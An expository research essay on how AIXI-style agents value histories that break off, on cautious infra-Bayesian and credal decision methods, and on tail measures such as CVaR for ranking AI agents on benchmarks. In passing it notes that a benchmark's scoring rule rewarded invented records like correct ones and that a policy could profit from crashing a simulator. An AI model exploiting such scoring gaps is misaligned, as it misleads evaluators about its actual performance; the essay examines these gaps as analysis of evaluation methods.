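AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what the agent will observe. Some get stuck in a loop and stop producing predictions. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the mixture has to include them.

Suppose that two programs have equal weight. One gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the next symbol, and the other never produces any more output. The mixture then gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/4 each, and the remaining half is missing. A function that allows such gaps is called a semimeasure. If ν(x) is the probability that a sequence starts with x, a semimeasure satisfies

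ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa)

where the sum runs over every symbol a that could follow x. The difference between the two sides is the probability missing after x. For an ordinary distribution it is always zero.

### Death or ignorance

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that a reward maximiser behaves exactly as if dying meant entering a state with zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if all rewards are negative. This means that adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's behaviour, which it could not do if the probabilities summed to one.

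Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest instead that a program that stops predicting may simply be a defective model, which leaves the agent ignorant of what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. On their reading, a semimeasure ν defines the credal set of all ordinary distributions that give each event at least as much probability as ν does, so the probability missing after x can be spread over the continuations of x in any way.

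Martin and colleagues show that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. Suppose it starts with even odds between a safe environment and one that is identical except that it ends with probability one half at each step. After surviving ten steps, it assigns odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the safe environment. This confidence is worrying if the missing probability is a chance of death, because the agent can never observe the evidence against it. If the missing probability is ignorance, the update is unremarkable, since programs that keep predicting should gain weight over programs that have stopped.

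### Valuing a history that breaks off

To value a policy under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter use a Choquet integral. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

The integral is the continuous version of sorting the payoffs and weighting each increase from one payoff to the next by the probability of getting at least the higher payoff. The probability missing after x counts towards the event "utility of at least b" only if every continuation of x has a utility of at least b. The integral therefore equals an ordinary expectation in which a history that breaks off has the utility of its worst continuation.

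The value also equals the minimum expected utility over the credal set, because the worst distribution puts all the missing probability on the worst continuations. If 20% of the probability is missing from the start and the rest follows the gamble that pays 0, 4, 6 or 10, the value is 4, the same as under 20% contamination.

The usual value function for these agents multiplies each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, and adds up the results. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the same value if the set of possible rewards is finite, includes zero and has no negative values. The worst continuation then gives no reward, so a history that breaks off is worth what the agent had collected by then, just as if the agent had died. AIXI's usual value function was therefore already a lower prevision, though it wasn't designed as one.

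An older definition of AIXI's value counts only the rewards in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which this leads to a bad choice. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Another gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the older definition chooses the tiny reward because the definition doesn't count the reward of 1.

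The two readings can differ for other utilities. For instance, an agent might rank an early end above the worst continuation, and no Choquet integral of this kind can represent that preference.

### The perilous environment

An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows how much depends on whether zero is a possible reward. At each step, the agent chooses between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 2. If it chooses the second, the history has a one-half probability of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^−t, so the weights sum to one.

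A careful policy that always takes the first action has a value of 1. A risky policy that always takes the second receives its reward at step t with probability 2^−t, so its usual value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which makes it worse than the careful policy.

Now suppose that 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of the risky policy is then higher than its usual value, but they don't calculate it. Every continuation pays at least 1 at every step, so a total of 1 is guaranteed. The second unit of reward is guaranteed only while the history lasts, and it adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The Choquet value is therefore 4/3, and the risky policy now ranks above the careful one. (This figure and the other calculations for this environment are new.)

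Among all policies, always taking the careful action ranks best by the usual value and worst by the Choquet value. It ranks worst by the Choquet value because every policy is guaranteed at least 1 and the careful policy never gets more than 1. Evaluators could therefore describe the same agent as perfectly pursuing reward or perfectly avoiding it, depending on which value they use.

Assuming the worst favours the risky policy because even the worst continuation after a break gives a reward of 1 at every step, the same as the careful policy earns. Under every distribution in the credal set, the risky policy is worth between 4/3 and 2, and an agent that assumed the best would choose it too. The usual value ranks the careful policy higher only because it assigns a reward of zero after a break, which is worse than anything the credal set allows.

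If the lowest possible reward is m instead of 1, the risky policy's Choquet value is (2/3)(1 + m). The ranking changes at m = 1/2, so an evaluator can reverse it by adding zero to the list of possible rewards, even if the environment never gives a reward of zero. The contamination functional had the same weakness.

Another option is normalisation, which rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to one. This amounts to ignoring the programs that have stopped. The table compares the treatments, first with rewards of 1 and 2 and then with every reward lowered by 2.

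| Policy and treatment | Value with rewards 1 and 2 | Value with rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful policy, any treatment | 1 | −1 |
| Risky policy, counting only histories that never end | 0 | 0 |
| Risky policy, death | 2/3 | 0 |
| Risky policy, worst continuation | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| Risky policy, normalisation | 2 | 0 |

Lowering the rewards reverses the ranking under the death reading, as it does for the agents studied by Martin and his colleagues. Under the Choquet value, the risky policy stays ahead by the same 1/3. A goal-directedness score should be translation invariant, and the Choquet value is, but using it requires the evaluator to specify the lowest possible reward. The death reading can be used without that information, but it requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero.

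Normalisation has an advantage for prediction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe binary sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it and an adversary chooses the others. The unnormalised mixture can fail to learn this pattern, while the normalised one always learns it. For scoring policies, however, normalisation seems the most dangerous treatment, because it gives the risky policy a value of 2, the same value it would have without the risk.

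### What can be computed

The strongest argument for the Choquet value is mathematical. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to it, even though nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of a policy has this property under three conditions:

- The utility is never negative and is itself lower semicomputable.
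- The semimeasure that the policy and environment produce together is lower semicomputable.
- The utility is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it.

The value of the best policy also has this property if the environment is lower semicomputable. Continuity also guarantees that a best policy exists. Without continuity, one may not exist. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, so no policy is best.

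A program that has produced nothing for an hour may be stuck or just slow. The Choquet calculation assumes the worst continuation for that program's share of the probability, so if the program later produces another prediction, the estimate can't fall. Under the death reading with negative rewards, the estimate can fall, because a late prediction may replace a reward of zero with a negative one.

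This advantage may not matter much. Leike and Hutter had already constructed a version of AIXI that a program can approximate and that is within any chosen margin of optimal. Their construction only requires estimates to converge, whether they rise or fall. Updating on observations also often destroys lower semicomputability, although the agent can avoid this by maximising the original integral over the histories that match its observations.

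Missing probability is avoidable. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026) constructs a mixture of all computable probability distributions without it. The algorithm checks each program's predictions in stages, stops adding constraints once they conflict or fail to arrive, and then completes the constraints it has into an ordinary distribution. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that no algorithm could approximate such a mixture. The new mixture isn't lower semicomputable, but neither is the older one after updating, so little may be lost. An agent that used the new mixture would have an ordinary expected utility, so there would be no need to choose whether to treat missing probability as death or as ignorance.

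Ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism either. Wyeth and Hutter say so themselves and suggest that a well-justified normalisation might be better. In *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), Wyeth calls the computability result one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural, but says its implications need further study. That seems right, because a value that is easier to approximate isn't necessarily a better guide to action. An agent can't plan for events it can't predict, so it has some reason to expect them to turn out worse than the ones it has planned for, but this supports assuming a mediocre continuation rather than the worst possible one.

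### Consequences for an intelligence score

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) write the sum that Legg and Hutter defined in *Universal Intelligence* as a policy's value in one mixture of semimeasures. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and if 0 is a possible reward, replacing each value with a Choquet value leaves the score unchanged. The score differs only for other reward sets or more general utilities, and anyone publishing it must then state the worst utility a continuation could have.

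A Choquet value of this kind is an ordinary expectation that assigns a fixed utility to each history that breaks off, so the value in a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of the values in each. For the same reason, a best plan remains best as the history unfolds, and an evaluator can compute MEG with ordinary soft value iteration after adding a final state for each break.

This is convenient, but the agent gets no credit for hedging. In the maze with the hidden cheese, a semimeasure could give going left a 0.3 probability of finding cheese and a 0.2 probability of finding none, with the other 0.5 missing. For going right, the probabilities could be 0.2 of finding cheese and 0.3 of finding none. The Choquet values are then 0.3 for left and 0.2 for right, and tossing a coin between them is worth 0.25, as under the per-action minimum. The coin toss was worth 0.5 earlier because both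 directions depend on the same unknown p, and missing probability can't express that dependence.

The Choquet value also doesn't change the weights on the environments. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts a large weight on an environment where the reward is zero forever once the agent deviates from some chosen policy. Under such priors, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. Taking the worst case over all such priors would not help, because some of them put nearly all the weight on an environment that never gives any reward.

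The same choice between treatments arises when a simulator crashes during ordinary testing. Suppose a policy averages 5 in the 80 runs that finish, and another 20 runs crash before it earns anything. Dropping the crashed runs, which corresponds to normalisation, gives a score of 5. Counting them as zero gives 4, and assuming the worst gives 2 if the lowest possible utility is −10. A second policy that never crashes and averages 4.5 ranks below the first if crashed runs are dropped, but above it under the other two treatments. Dropping crashed runs is especially risky if the policy's own behaviour causes the crashes, because the policy then benefits from leaving the conditions that the simulator can handle. An evaluator should therefore fix the treatment and the lowest possible utility before the runs begin, and publish the number of crashes for each policy.

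## What robust evaluation gained and lost in experiments

An agent that guards against a bad environment does worse than it could have whenever the environment turns out to be good. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss most directly, by comparing their infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian agents on bandits, which are repeated choices between options, called arms, that give random rewards. They first checked the software by giving both kinds of agent the same hypotheses and prior. The agents behaved identically in four two-armed bandits, as the theory predicts.

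### Two arms with unknown odds

In the first real test, each arm pays either 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The environment picks both probabilities again at every step by an unknown rule, so past payoffs don't help predict the next one. The lower previsions are 0.3 and 0.4, and the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2.

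The regret from pulling arm 1 is at most 0.5 per step, which occurs when arm 1 yields a reward with probability 0.3 and arm 2 with probability 0.8. For arm 2, the maximum is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Over 100 steps, regret can therefore reach 50 for an agent that always pulls arm 1 and 30 for one that always pulls arm 2.

Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. So would an agent certain of any of the four corners except the one where arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with 0.4, which is the only corner where arm 1 is better. Over the whole range, arm 1 is better in only 28% of cases. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore outperforms a Bayesian with an unlucky prior, but not one with an ordinary prior.

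It also doesn't minimise worst-case regret, because it maximises its guaranteed payoff instead. An agent that pulled arm 1 with probability 3/8 would have a regret of at most 0.19 per step, provided the environment sets the odds before the agent draws its action. But its guaranteed payoff would be 0.36 instead of 0.4.

### A trap that may not exist

The second test allows learning. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. The table gives regrets for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest.

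| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The regrets imply runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm. In a risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once in its median run. The Bayesian with the bad prior pulled it about 64 times, roughly the number of pulls it typically takes to trigger a first catastrophe. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses only 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent worked out which arm had the higher reward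 in order to avoid it, and its regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

The Bayesian agent still had high regret under the bad prior when it explored more. With Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, its median regret was 595.2. Under the good prior, its median regret rose from 9.6 to 28.8, because exploring means pulling the trapped arm.

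The comparison with the bad prior isn't very fair, since that prior gives 1% to something that happens 99% of the time. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm has the higher reward, it should avoid that arm if 0.7 − 10α is less than 0.3, where α is its probability for a risky world, which is true for any α above 4%. A Bayesian agent that started at only 10% would have avoided the trap as reliably as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have given up the same reward in safe worlds.

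The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it didn't require anyone to choose α, although someone still had to include the risky world among its hypotheses. Both agents' hypotheses also included the true world, so the experiment tests how they handle a wrong prior. It doesn't test how they handle an incomplete list of models, which is the problem infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve.

The mostly safe world is more instructive about scoring agents than the mostly risky one. Suppose an evaluator knows that the chance of a risky world is 1% and watches the infra-Bayesian agent after it has identified the arms. The agent always chooses the arm with the lower expected utility, 0.3 rather than 0.6, so its MEG under expected utility is zero if β must be positive. Under lower prevision, the chosen arm is still worth 0.3 but the other is worth −9.3, so the same behaviour scores the full 0.69 nats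 per choice. (These scores are new.) In the mostly risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent and the well-informed Bayesian had the same results, so an evaluator cannot distinguish them by their regrets.

Regret is also a poor measure of goal-directedness. The Bayesian agent with the bad prior lost more than 600, but it was pursuing reward as well as its beliefs allowed. Its MEG score, computed with those beliefs, would be close to the maximum until the first catastrophe.

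Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy and puts $10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing $1. Leaving the open box raises the chance of the $10 by 2α − 1, so it is the better choice when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent found the best policy at every accuracy, but it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so worst-case evaluation did not contribute to this success. An evaluator who treated the contents of the boxes as already fixed would conclude that the agent was giving up a dollar each time it left the open box.

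### Patients and drivers

Löhr and colleagues tested their credal method on a more complex problem, a simulated hospital triage. In the simulation, 55% of patients are healthy, 25% have flu and 20% have sepsis. The system can send a patient home, treat for flu or admit to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one incurs a loss of 8. The researchers removed 95% of the septic patients with unusual symptoms from the training data, leaving about six, but kept all the healthy patients with similar symptoms.

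A standard classifier that chose the action with the lowest expected cost had a mean cost of 1.63 and a CVaR of 10.2. The credal method had a mean cost of 1.97 and a CVaR of 6.7, so it cut the tail cost by about a third and raised the mean by about a fifth. Applying the same tail-averse rule to a single predicted distribution, or to credal sets from an ensemble of ten networks, also reduced the CVaR, but at about three times the mean cost, because it sent nearly every patient to intensive care. Admitting everyone would have a mean cost of 5.8.

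With 30 of the unusual septic cases in the training data instead of six, most of the advantage disappeared. CVaR was 6.49 for the credal method, 6.36 for the ensemble and 7.4 for the standard classifier. So the benefit came from handling missing evidence, and the researchers had designed the data so that evidence was missing where mistakes were most harmful.

In their driving task, the amount of expected reward lost to caution depended on the map. On the smaller map, the risky short route had an expected reward of 20.4 and the safe detour always gave 14, so the credal planner gave up nearly a third of the expected reward by taking the detour. On the larger map, the figures were 169.4 and 164, a loss of only 3%. There, the planner that applied CVaR to observed frequencies was reliably safe only once it had at least 167 observations of each hazardous cell, while the credal planner took the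 detour from the first observation. It did so only because it had plenty of data on the safe roads. If it had also had few observations of those roads, the detour would have looked dangerous too.

The planner that simply maximised estimated reward averaged 19.1 on the small map. It ranks above the credal planner by mean reward but below it by CVaR. The researchers computed both figures with the true crash probability, so this reversal is not evidence about ambiguity. Only the gap between the two planners that used CVaR shows the effect of the credal set.

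Löhr and colleagues also varied the size of the credal set in image classification. As the sets grew to include every distribution, the predictions approached equal probabilities for all classes, whatever the image showed. These predictions scored well on CVaR but badly on average. A system that ignores its input can therefore get a good tail score despite showing almost no goal-directedness. To detect this, they included a uniform prediction among their baselines. MEG's comparison with random choice is a similar safeguard.

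### Learning what can be guaranteed

In the bandit with unknown odds, regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but it can grow more slowly against an easier benchmark. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) compares an agent with the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. In this bandit the guarantee is 0.4 per step, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 would have paid 0.7. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark over the best policy in hindsight because, for some sequential problems, regret against that policy has to grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

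Each hypothesis in the framework assigns a credal set to every action. Nature can choose a different member of the set at each step, even in response to what the agent has done. The framework assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but a true hypothesis only has to bound the environment's behaviour. This is a much weaker assumption than requiring the exact environment to be among the hypotheses.

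To learn which hypotheses hold, the agent runs an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's forecast contradicts it. The agent sets the forecast so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can profit indefinitely, so the forecast can't contradict a true hypothesis for long.

Accuracy in this sense isn't enough. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never contradicts the hypothesis, but it is always too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

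For problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the proven regret bound over T episodes is about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). At 10,000 episodes, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one admissible environment in which the expected reward per episode never exceeds 1.

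An agent with low regret in this sense also takes advantage of favourable environments. If several hypotheses on its list are true, it earns about as much as the highest guarantee among them. If the list for the two-armed bandit also included "arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6", and this was true, the agent would learn to pull arm 1. Aryal and colleagues' agent never would, because its only hypothesis was the pair of intervals. An evaluator who sees an agent ignoring an arm that pays often therefore needs to know which hypotheses the agent considers before judging whether it is cautious or failing to learn.

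None of these bounds limits the computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has a regret of about √T, which is the best possible growth rate. (They first had T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it.) The algorithm requires a special structure:

- The actions and the outcomes each fill a ball, and the reward is linear in both.
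- Each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations.
- The solutions of those equations cut through the ball of outcomes at a definite angle and never merely graze it.

The problem becomes NP-hard with a small change, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or letting the actions fill a general polytope. This means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the action with the best guarantee, even when the agent knows the true hypothesis.

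This affects evaluators too, because they must find the same best guarantee to rescale a lower prevision so that the best policy scores 1. When there are only a few actions, the evaluator can easily compute each one's lower prevision and compare them. The hardness results matter for systems that choose among a continuum of actions in many dimensions.

### Do tail results change the ranking of AI agents?

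They sometimes do, mostly among agents with similar averages. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to extract trade records from a simulated data service that produced errors and duplicates. Each model did five tasks with ten random seeds. A score of 1 meant the model had submitted exactly the right records.

| Model | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 | Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 |
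|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 60% |

GPT-5 had a higher mean than Haiku and a larger share of runs above a threshold, but Haiku had the higher CVaR. Haiku's worst run scored 0.787, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o each had at least one run that scored 0. Claude Fable 5 had both the highest mean and the highest worst-case score, so considering the worst case didn't change which model ranked first.

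The reversal between GPT-5 and Haiku depends on very little data, because CVaR at 0.2 uses only the ten worst of 50 runs. If one of GPT-5's zeros had been 0.8, its CVaR would have been 0.80 and there would have been no difference between the two models.

The experiment gives stronger reason for caution about the utility function. In the benchmark's original form, fixed software around the model handled retries, duplicates and submission, and the scoring rule gave invented records the same score, 0.987, as correct ones. When seven of the models were tested with that software, they all submitted identical data. Any functional of those scores, cautious or not, would have measured the software rather than the models.

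When every run simply passes or fails, CVaR can tie agents with different pass rates but can't reverse their order. An agent that passes with probability p has a CVaR at level a of 1 − (1 − p)/a, or zero if it fails more often than a. This value never falls as p rises. More generally, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that CVaR moves exactly with the mean if runs fall short of the maximum return less often than a. To get extra information from the tail, an evaluator therefore needs scores that reflect partial credit or degrees of harm, and failures that aren't too rare for the chosen level.

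Partial credit also preserves differences between models that strict criteria would hide. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, with five runs per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 67.3%, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. Four of the weaker models averaged between 32% and 40% with partial credit, but would have scored between 1% and 4% if only full credit had counted.

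The figures so far measure variation between runs under the benchmark's own conditions, which is chance rather than ambiguity. A model's minimum score across environments is closer to a lower prevision. *DataTrace* (2026) reports this minimum for seven models that trace data problems to their causes in 13 environments. Accuracy in a model's worst environment ranged from 0 to 0.5, a weakness that does not show in the averages. The ranking by overall score was stable at the top and bottom but uncertain in the middle.

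But such a minimum can be based on as few as six episodes. With six episodes in each of 13 environments, an agent that had a 50% chance of being right in any episode would have about an 18% chance of scoring zero in at least one environment. Some of the reported zeros may therefore be due to chance.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that, on published leaderboards, reweighting the target and allowing for uncertainty left close comparisons unresolved more often than it reversed them. This agrees with the evidence from the other benchmarks and favours publishing a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. The choice of target can still change scores substantially. On one benchmark, scores rose by 18 to 20 points when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, an optimistic counterpart to the rule that every attempt must succeed.

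Some summaries that look like tail measures are actually expectations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on twelve measures and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They keep safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Yet their safety score is itself an expectation, calculated as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. A 1% chance of the most severe violation (severity 1) and a 4% chance of a mild one (severity 0.25) both give 0.99.

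Their measure of consistency has a different limitation. An agent that always fails gets the same maximum score as one that always succeeds, much as MEG scores pursuing and avoiding a goal equally.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports CVaR at 0.25 as a percentage of the mean for language models trained on preferences and finds higher percentages after training with entropic or CVaR objectives. This ratio depends on where the utility scale places zero. A gamble that pays 0, 4, 6 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a CVaR at 0.5 of 2, which gives 40%. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the ratio to 80%, although the differences between payoffs stay the same. Subtracting CVaR from the mean would avoid this problem.

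More runs would settle many of these close comparisons, but runs of AI agents are expensive. Bourigault and colleagues reduce the cost when an evaluator can start the system at any step and sample what happens next. They use a small pilot sample to estimate how much the outcome of each step affects the CVaR, then spend most of the budget on the steps that affect it most. In a cliff-walking grid, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs on the same budget. Because a small pilot can miss the rare outcome that the evaluator is trying to measure, one variant gives half its budget to the steps the system visits most often. In six-step reviews of financial questions by a language model, this variant had an error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than complete runs.
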